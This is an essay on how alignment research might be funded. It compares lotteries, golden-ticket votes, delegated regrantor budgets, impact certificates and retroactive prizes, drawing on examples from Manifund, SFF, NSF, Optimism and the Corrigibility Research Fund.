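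These results are encouraging for a funder worried about people who never apply. A logician who assumes that a funder's friends always win might apply if winners are drawn by lottery. But lotteries can also put people off. At Leeds, three of the twelve applicants who answered a survey said the role of chance had made them less keen to apply, and one almost didn't apply.

The academy's figures cover people rather than ideas, and nobody has yet shown that its lottery funded more unusual or better research. The academy says it needs more time to see what the grants produce. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, includes how innovative or conservative projects are in a list of outcomes that trials like this might measure, but researchers are still working out a standard set.

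Alignment grants are also often much larger than £10,000. A lottery suits a theorist who wants six months to try an idea, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a lab can pay its dozen staff next year. Leeds was sensible to leave its follow-up projects out of the draw.

### A vote that overrules the panel

A golden ticket lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel opposes it. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version since 2017 in its Villum Experiment, a programme for research that challenges the norm, where each reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal per round. RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*, a set of talks for research funders, adds that the reviewers see anonymous proposals and don't interact with one another. A reviewer who is alone in favouring a proposal therefore can't lose confidence after hearing the others'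 criticism.

Many rejected proposals could be funded if one reviewer's support were enough. In four sections of one Swiss call, 53 of the 239 rejected proposals (22%) received a vote high enough for funding from at least one reviewer.

A ticket keeps one reviewer's support from being averaged away, so it helps when at least one reviewer doesn't share the panel's bias. A bigger panel is more likely to include such a reviewer, but only slightly more likely if its members all learned the subject from the same people. Even a reviewer who likes the proposal may prefer to use the ticket on something else.

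In April, NSF, one of the US agencies behind AI Forge, proposed a trial of golden tickets in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). In September, its acting director said in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that tickets could help ideas that are too divisive for a committee and attract better reviewers. Every funded proposal would still have to be scientifically rigorous. That condition is reasonable, but a panel might use it to block a ticket by calling unfamiliar work unsound. NSF's technology directorate is already piloting the idea, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*.

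Some researchers told Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, that the new NSF office for studying funding methods could become a route for political interference in grants. Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, said the office had to be "independent and trusted". Each ticket lets one reviewer control a grant, so the choice of reviewers becomes more important. If officials picked reviewers for their politics, colleagues on the panel couldn't outvote them.

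### Wang's test of lone enthusiasm

Neither Villum nor NSF has published evidence that golden tickets pick better research than other methods. The closest test is Wang's study of papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang asks which of them the conference should have accepted if it had room for a few more.

Wang ranked 10,625 rejected papers in several ways, including by average review score. To imitate a golden ticket, Wang also ranked papers by how far their highest score exceeded their second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. From each ranking, Wang took the top papers, equal in number to 10% of the papers accepted that year, and found their citation percentile after two years, which shows where each paper stood among all that year's submissions.

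| How Wang chose the extra papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 points higher |
| One reviewer's unusual enthusiasm | 1.1 points lower |

Choosing by average score beat choosing by one reviewer's enthusiasm by 7.75 points, with an uncertainty range of 4.35 to 11.09. The last two results in the table are too close to zero to distinguish from a lottery. Choosing by the highest single score did well mainly because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for that.

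Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers, matched by year, average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. The two groups' citations were almost identical, differing by 0.17 points, so a lone supporter's high score seems to have been mostly noise.

But nobody in this study used a golden ticket. ICLR reviewers can give high scores to as many papers as they like, and Wang couldn't tell a generous reviewer from one who saw exceptional promise in a paper. A reviewer with only one ticket would have to choose carefully, and might know things they can't express in a score. Citation records were also missing for 30% of the papers.

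### Are citations the right test for alignment?

Citations come from the same community as the reviews. If most machine-learning researchers undervalue an unfamiliar approach, they will score it low as reviewers and then not cite it as authors, so average scores would predict citations well even if the whole field were wrong. Wang's result is therefore good evidence that averaging removes noise, but it provides very little evidence about a bias that everyone shares.

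Two years is also a short time for people to start reading about a new approach. Wang got a similar result over three years, but a theory of alignment might matter only once someone builds the kind of system it describes. A paper that leads one AI company to change how it trains models could be worth more than a benchmark with a thousand citations.

Averages can also hide rare successes. Suppose one method picks ten projects that all end up at the 60th percentile, while another picks nine at the 45th and one at the 99th. The first method has the better average, 60 against about 50, but a funder that needs a single breakthrough would prefer the second. Wang acknowledges that the study can't show which method finds more exceptional work.

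None of this shows that golden tickets work, but they may still work for the projects that matter most here. Villum could learn more by tracking the proposals its reviewers rescued and similar ones that no reviewer rescued. An alignment funder could do the same and ask people from several agendas to judge the results without knowing how each project got its money.

### Giving other people a budget

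A funder can avoid panels by giving individuals their own budgets. Manifund calls these people regrantors. They make grants on their own judgement, the platform publishes the projects, and the money can arrive within days. By 1 November 2026, about 167 projects had received $7.05 million through Manifund that year, an average of about $42,000 each.

One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the Falcon Fund, which started in April with $500,000 for grants, mostly of $25,000 to $150,000. It had given $140,000 to five projects by the end of September. Lightcone Commons also invites "direct grantors" to make immediate grants on their own. It repays them from the first money the project gets in the next round, so they, like SFF's Speculators, have a reason to back projects that evaluators will like.

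Manifund's bulletin doesn't break its totals down by regrantor, so it can't show whether regrantors choose differently from one another or from Coefficient, though someone could work this out from the public project pages. The money is less spread out than the number of projects suggests. If Manifund's total includes the grants that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made through the platform, that fund directed 39% of the money, and the effective number of decision-makers is at most about 6.5, however many regrantors share the rest.

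Delegated budgets remove the need for agreement and limit each person's biases to one part of the money. But they diversify a portfolio only if the people who hold them judge projects differently. Ten regrantors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 diversify it less than two independent ones would. Errors could easily be that correlated if a funder gives budgets to ten people it already knows and trusts.

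Before choosing regrantors, a funder could ask candidates to rank 20 old proposals and explain the ranking. It should look for people who give good reasons for disagreeing with its staff. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a careless candidate would also produce an unusual ranking.

### Dividing $10 million among 100 applications

Suppose a new donor wants to spend $10 million on technical alignment. It receives the 100 proposals from the earlier example, and each asks for $250,000, so it can afford 40 grants. Three reviewers check every proposal and score it separately. They share the bias against unfamiliar approaches, although the donor doesn't know this. They pass 48 familiar proposals and 6 unfamiliar ones. The donor could divide the money like this:

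| Method | Amount | Grants | Who can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average scores | $4 million | 16 | Proposals that passed the screen |
| Lottery | $2 million | 8 | The other 38 that passed |
| Golden tickets | $1 million | 4 | The 46 that failed |
| Delegated budgets | $3 million | about 12 | Anyone, including people who never applied |

The largest share of the money goes to proposals chosen by average score because that method has the best evidence behind it. It will mostly select familiar work, with about one unfamiliar proposal among the 16.

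Each proposal in the lottery has a 21% chance of winning, and about one of the eight winners will be unfamiliar. That makes about two unfamiliar proposals among the first 24 grants, compared with 1.7 if the donor had awarded all 24 by score. Their fair share would be 4.8, so the lottery barely helps them. It is mainly useful for testing the reviewers. If the eight winners do as well as the 16 top-scoring projects over several rounds, the reviewers' rankings aren't adding much, and the donor can award more of the money by lottery and less by score.

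The four golden tickets could help more, even though they cost half as much. Proposals that passed already have a chance in the lottery, so the donor should allow the tickets to be used only on those that failed. It should give the tickets to four readers from outside the panel, since the panel's members share the bias. If all four readers picked unfamiliar proposals, six of the 28 grants would go to such proposals, slightly more than their fair share of 5.6. But if the reviewers were right to reject those four, the donor would have wasted $1 million. Wang's results are a good reason not to risk more than that yet.

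The last $3 million is split equally among four people, who each get $750,000 to give out as grants. Only this method can fund someone who never applied. One of the four might expect dangerous AI to look nothing like today's language models, and another might work in a country where the donor knows nobody. This is the least tested of the four methods, so the donor is relying mainly on its choice of people.

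The donor should keep a veto over projects that could do serious harm. If eight people can each make a grant alone, and each has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. The donor should use the veto only to prevent harm, because also vetoing projects it finds unpromising would bring back the bias it was trying to avoid.

These amounts should depend on the donor's circumstances. If the donor's three reviewers already advise SFF or Lightcone Commons, the first $4 million will largely repeat other funders' choices, and the donor could move half of it to the delegated budgets. If the donor can't find four competent people who think differently from its reviewers, the delegated budgets would add little variety, and it would do better to award that $3 million by average score.

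## Paying after the results are known

A donor who can't tell in advance whose judgement to trust could wait and pay for work that has already succeeded, which is called retroactive funding. Its main attraction is that finished work may be easier to judge than plans. Reviewers who disagree about whether a new verification method will work may agree quickly once it has found a serious bug.

If people expect such payments, someone with an unpopular view can fund work based on it now. Suppose every funder gives the Warsaw logician's odd idea about verification a 5% chance of success, but one person who knows the subject well gives it 20%. That person can pay for the work and collect the later payment if it proves useful, without persuading anyone before there are results.

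Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who studies how AI may develop, argued early on for buying only completed work. But they acknowledge in *Projections vs. Evaluations* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) that somebody still has to pay for the work while it is going on. That could be the researchers themselves or a donor who believes in them.

### An impact certificate from issue to resale

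An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a piece of work. In Christiano's original proposal, anyone who did something good could create one with a public statement and then sell some or all of it. Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes a version in which an auction raises money before the work begins.

Suppose the logician needs at least $50,000 and offers the whole certificate for sale. Each investor bids an amount and says what the entire project is worth:

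| Investor | Bid | Value placed on the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Second | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Third | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Fourth | $30,000 | $50,000 |

Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until it has sold every share, and all the winners buy at the lowest winning valuation. Here the first three investors win and buy at a $60,000 valuation, so the logician gets $60,000 and the second investor owns half the certificate. If the bids had not reached the minimum, the project would not have gone ahead.

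Investors can trade their shares while the work continues. If a foundation later decides the finished work is worth $300,000 and buys the whole certificate, the second investor receives $150,000. For legal reasons, Manifund's investors can use their profits only for charity, so a successful investor gains influence over future projects.

### The backer's sum

Suppose a single backer pays the logician's $50,000 and expects a 20% chance that a funder will later buy the work for $300,000. The expected return is 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000, which is $10,000 more than the cost. Someone who puts the chance at 5% expects only $15,000 and doesn't back the work.

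A backer who has to wait three years for a $10,000 profit would do better to invest the $50,000 elsewhere at 7% a year, which would earn about $11,000. The backer also loses everything four times out of five. Even a backer of ten independent projects like this has an 11% chance of never being paid.

The deal also fails if the backer doubts that the funder will value the work. If the backer is only 70% sure that the funder would pay for a success, the expected return falls to 0.2 × 0.7 × $300,000 = $42,000. The backer loses money on average unless that confidence is at least 83%. A larger offer could make up for the doubt, but at 50% confidence the funder would have to offer $500,000 for the backer to break even.

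These sums matter less to a backer who would have donated the $50,000 anyway. For that person, any repayment is a bonus that can pay for the next project. Retroactive funding may therefore work better for small donors with good judgement than for investors looking for a profit.

The scheme makes sense for the funder if backers choose projects better than its own staff do. Five projects like the logician's cost $250,000 and produce one success on average, for which the funder pays $300,000. Funding all five itself would have saved it $50,000, if its staff had known which five to choose. But if only 10% of the projects they choose succeed, each success costs the funder $500,000 on average.

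### What happened when people tried it

Christiano and Grace tested the idea in 2015 with the Impact Purchase, which had a budget of $10,000. They received eight submissions in the first round and bought two certificates, according to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). They paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn about donation matching, and Kuhn told readers to consider the post only half as much of a good deed as before. They also paid $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for readers of an online novel. At those prices, the whole post was worth $1,200 and all the organising about $13,300.

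The two judges admitted that their evaluations were rough, because careful ones would have taken too much time for such small sums. In the third round, they bought 1/70th of the work of organising a community group in Melbourne for $1,700, which implied a value of $119,000 for the whole. This valuation was significantly higher than in the previous round, so the prices were probably rough too. Two other people bought certificates in that round, and the organisers resold $700 of theirs. For the final round, they cut the application to a one-sentence description, a price and an optional link.

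Manifund tried certificates on a larger scale in 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander judged the results of 20 forecasting projects and divided $30,000 among them. In comments published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Manifund's founder estimated that outside investors had paid $26,000 for work worth roughly $21,000 to $31,000. The investors did about as well as they could have hoped, but Manifund sent only $45,000 to projects through certificates that year, compared with $2.01 million through ordinary grants.

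Manifund had the most trouble recruiting final buyers, because most donors are used to paying before the work is done. Investors who could assess projects well were also scarce, and few seemed to look for good projects or help the ones they had backed. A famous judge and a large prize weren't enough to solve this when Manifund offered certificates to entrants in Open Philanthropy's $225,000 essay contest. Only five essays got one, and none of them won.

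The next test was closer to what an unpopular alignment project needs. In 2024, Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the other applicants look for investors. Manifund (2024) listed five possible final buyers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund and Alexander's own next round of grants. Investors could therefore back a project that Alexander had rejected, but they might later have to convince Alexander himself. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, so anyone holding a certificate for slower work has lost one possible buyer.

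Manifund still believes in the idea, but *What happened to impact markets* concedes that Manifund's plan to prove it through small tests "didn't pan out". After investors paid for the first projects, the team had to wait six months for results. The article now recommends that founders start ordinary companies, where early backers can own shares and a large funder can pay for finished work. That wouldn't help the many alignment groups that are already charities.

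Optimism, a cryptocurrency project that pays people for software and other work useful to its network, has run the largest experiment. It reasons that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. According to notes on Vitalik Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, 22 judges divided $1 million among 58 projects in the first round. In the second, 69 judges divided 10 million of Optimism's tokens. In the third, 146 judges considered 644 projects and divided 30 million tokens, worth about $90 million, among 501 of them.

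That was too many projects to assess thoroughly. Gitcoin, another cryptocurrency funding project, reports that some applicants designed their profiles to attract votes rather than to show results. Judges also chose which applications to read, and some may not have had enough reviewers as a result, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 Learnings & Reflections*. Judging finished work still takes time, even if it may be easier than judging plans.

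*Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* adds that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable, but bad at judging how much more. This is a problem for backers, who need to predict how much a project will be paid as well as how it will rank. In its fourth round, Optimism asked judges to vote on measures of network activity instead of individual projects. Alignment has no comparable measure, since even citations partly reflect reviewers' tastes.

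### Speculation Grants

SFF has a related scheme large enough to matter for alignment, though it also covers other AI safety work. Its roughly 40 Speculators share about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. If a Speculator gives a theory group $50,000 and the group is then recommended for $200,000 in the next main round, it receives the remaining $150,000. If the group gets no recommendation, it keeps the $50,000 and the Speculator's budget shrinks.

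The terms can leave room for unpopular choices. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's example, recommenders value a $50,000 grant only as highly as $33,000 of the round's best spending. The grant still earns back $99,000, because Jaan Tallinn sets the total for rewarding Speculators at three times the value of their grants. On those terms, a Speculator could match each such grant with another $50,000 grant that the recommenders considered worthless and still keep almost the same budget.

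But the recommenders often judge these grants within months, before most research has produced anything, so they are mainly looking at the same plan the Speculator saw. Speculation Grants get money to projects sooner, but they reward Speculators more for predicting a panel's opinion than for predicting results.

Speculators also influence which projects the panels see. According to Manifund, more than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Recommenders can add others, but applicants without a Speculator's support have had a much smaller chance of being evaluated. An applicant needs to convince only one of about 40 Speculators, though.

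*Lightcone Commons* gives its direct grantors less reason to take risks, because by default it never repays more than they spent. A $50,000 grant with a 20% chance of full repayment returns only $10,000 on average. Lightcone encourages funders to change this by giving bigger budgets to people whose past grants turned out well.

### Prizes for corrigibility research

The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for finished alignment work. A corrigible AI helps people notice and fix its flaws instead of resisting correction. The fund's manager, Max Harms, awarded $27,000 in prizes in July 2026 and $48,000 in September. He hoped to award at least $60,000 more in December.

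Researchers don't have to apply for the prizes. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms says the same work can win more than once, possibly in later years, which helps if the work's value takes time to become clear. The fund also makes ordinary grants, so researchers can get a grant first and a prize later. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

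Harms thinks most AI safety money goes to other topics and that very few people work directly on corrigibility, so the fund probably adds some variety. But one person decides both the grants and the prizes, subject to Lightcone's final approval. Harms is also unlikely to fund work that is incompatible with today's machine-learning methods. The fund therefore rests on the same assumption as much of Coefficient's technical portfolio, that dangerous AI will resemble current models.

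Harms has tried to limit the effect of personal taste. Researchers don't have to agree with Harms about what corrigibility is, and Harms has set aside some prize money for a critic of the whole idea. But in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms admits that publishing detailed opinions makes it easier for applicants to cater to them. Prizes should reduce this problem, because a plan is easier to tailor to Harms's views than a finished proof or experiment.

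Researchers must support themselves until a prize arrives. Harms would like investors to pay them early in return for a share of later prizes, but the investors would need to know roughly how much to expect. AI Alignment Awards, an earlier contest on corrigibility and a related problem, advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be much smaller. It received 118 submissions, and its largest prize was $16,000, so an investor who had counted on the maximum would have overestimated the top prize about sixfold.

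Prizes can also go to work that people would have done anyway. In Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, only three of the 20 valid submissions were new articles. Payments for old work might still encourage people to do more, but only if they trust that the payments will continue.

### When the same people judge the results

A backer gets paid for predicting what the final buyer will value, which may differ from what is useful. Suppose the logician's project has a 30% chance of success and a more familiar interpretability project has a 20% chance. The buyer would pay $300,000 for either success, but has a 95% chance of recognising a success in interpretability and only a 50% chance of recognising one in the logician's field. The expected payments are $57,000 for the interpretability project and $45,000 for the logician's. If each project costs $50,000, a backer who needs to break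 even will choose interpretability, despite believing that the logician is more likely to succeed.

The history of Timaeus, the research group that helped found Resolution, shows how this could happen in alignment. Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored its founder, so he knew things that most reviewers would not have. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution. By that estimate, the money Timaeus raised in 2023 grew 53-fold, and the regrantors' share would be worth $7.6 million.

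This is good evidence that the regrantors spotted a promising group early. But the 53-fold return measures how much Coefficient later paid, and it would be the same if all of Timaeus's theories turned out to be wrong. If small funders were paid based on this return, they would do best by looking for projects that Coefficient was about to fund. One reader of the article suggested a similar scheme, in which a large funder repays the small ones that funded a project first. That would speed up grants, but it would make small funders' choices more like Coefficient's.

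Retroactive funding is better at correcting shared mistakes about whether a method will work than mistakes about whether it will matter. If funders reject the logician because they think the method can't work on real programs, a working demonstration should change their minds. But it gives them no reason to reconsider if they think dangerous AI won't have the kind of flaw the method prevents.

Several final buyers would help if they think differently. With three buyers who each have an independent 50% chance of recognising the logician's success, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%, and the expected payment rises from $45,000 to about $79,000. If all three rely on the same adviser, it stays at $45,000. Buyers could also publish a test in advance, such as catching flaws that another team has hidden in a model. Backers would then need to guess less about the buyers' tastes, though those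 tastes would still affect the choice of test.

### Slow results and lucky gambles

Much alignment work has no visible result for years. A tool for detecting deception might pass tests on today's models within a year, but nobody can check whether it works on a far more capable model until someone builds one. By then it may be too late for a payment to encourage the work. Manifund suggests, half-jokingly, that the final buyer will probably be God, or a superintelligence that shares human aims.

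The first backer could resell the certificate instead of waiting for the final payment. If early results raise the chance of a $300,000 payment from 20% to 40%, the certificate's expected value doubles to $120,000. But the backer needs a buyer, and Manifund struggled to find enough investors. An investor who buys this early must also rely on signs such as papers and new grants, which reflect the opinions of reviewers and funders.

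Paying only for successes can also reward reckless projects. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of producing $300,000 of benefit and a 10% chance of doing $1 million of harm, perhaps by publishing a technique that helps people remove a model's safeguards. On average it does $40,000 more harm than good, before counting its cost. But a certificate can't be worth less than zero, so the backer ignores the harm and still expects $60,000.

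A buyer could refuse to reward projects that were bad gambles, even if they ended well. But it would then have to judge what the risks looked like beforehand, which is the kind of prediction that retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. A simpler rule is to exclude some types of work in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for example, won't pay for research that it expects to speed up AI capabilities noticeably.

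SFF could find out fairly cheaply whether it has been rewarding Speculators for good judgement or for guessing what its panels would favour. It could ask researchers from different agendas, who had never served as recommenders, to rank Speculation Grants from several years ago by what the projects achieved. If the Speculators whose budgets grew most had also backed the highest-ranked projects, the panels' early opinions would look like a good guide to results. If there was little connection, SFF could delay part of each Speculator's reward until a similar review.
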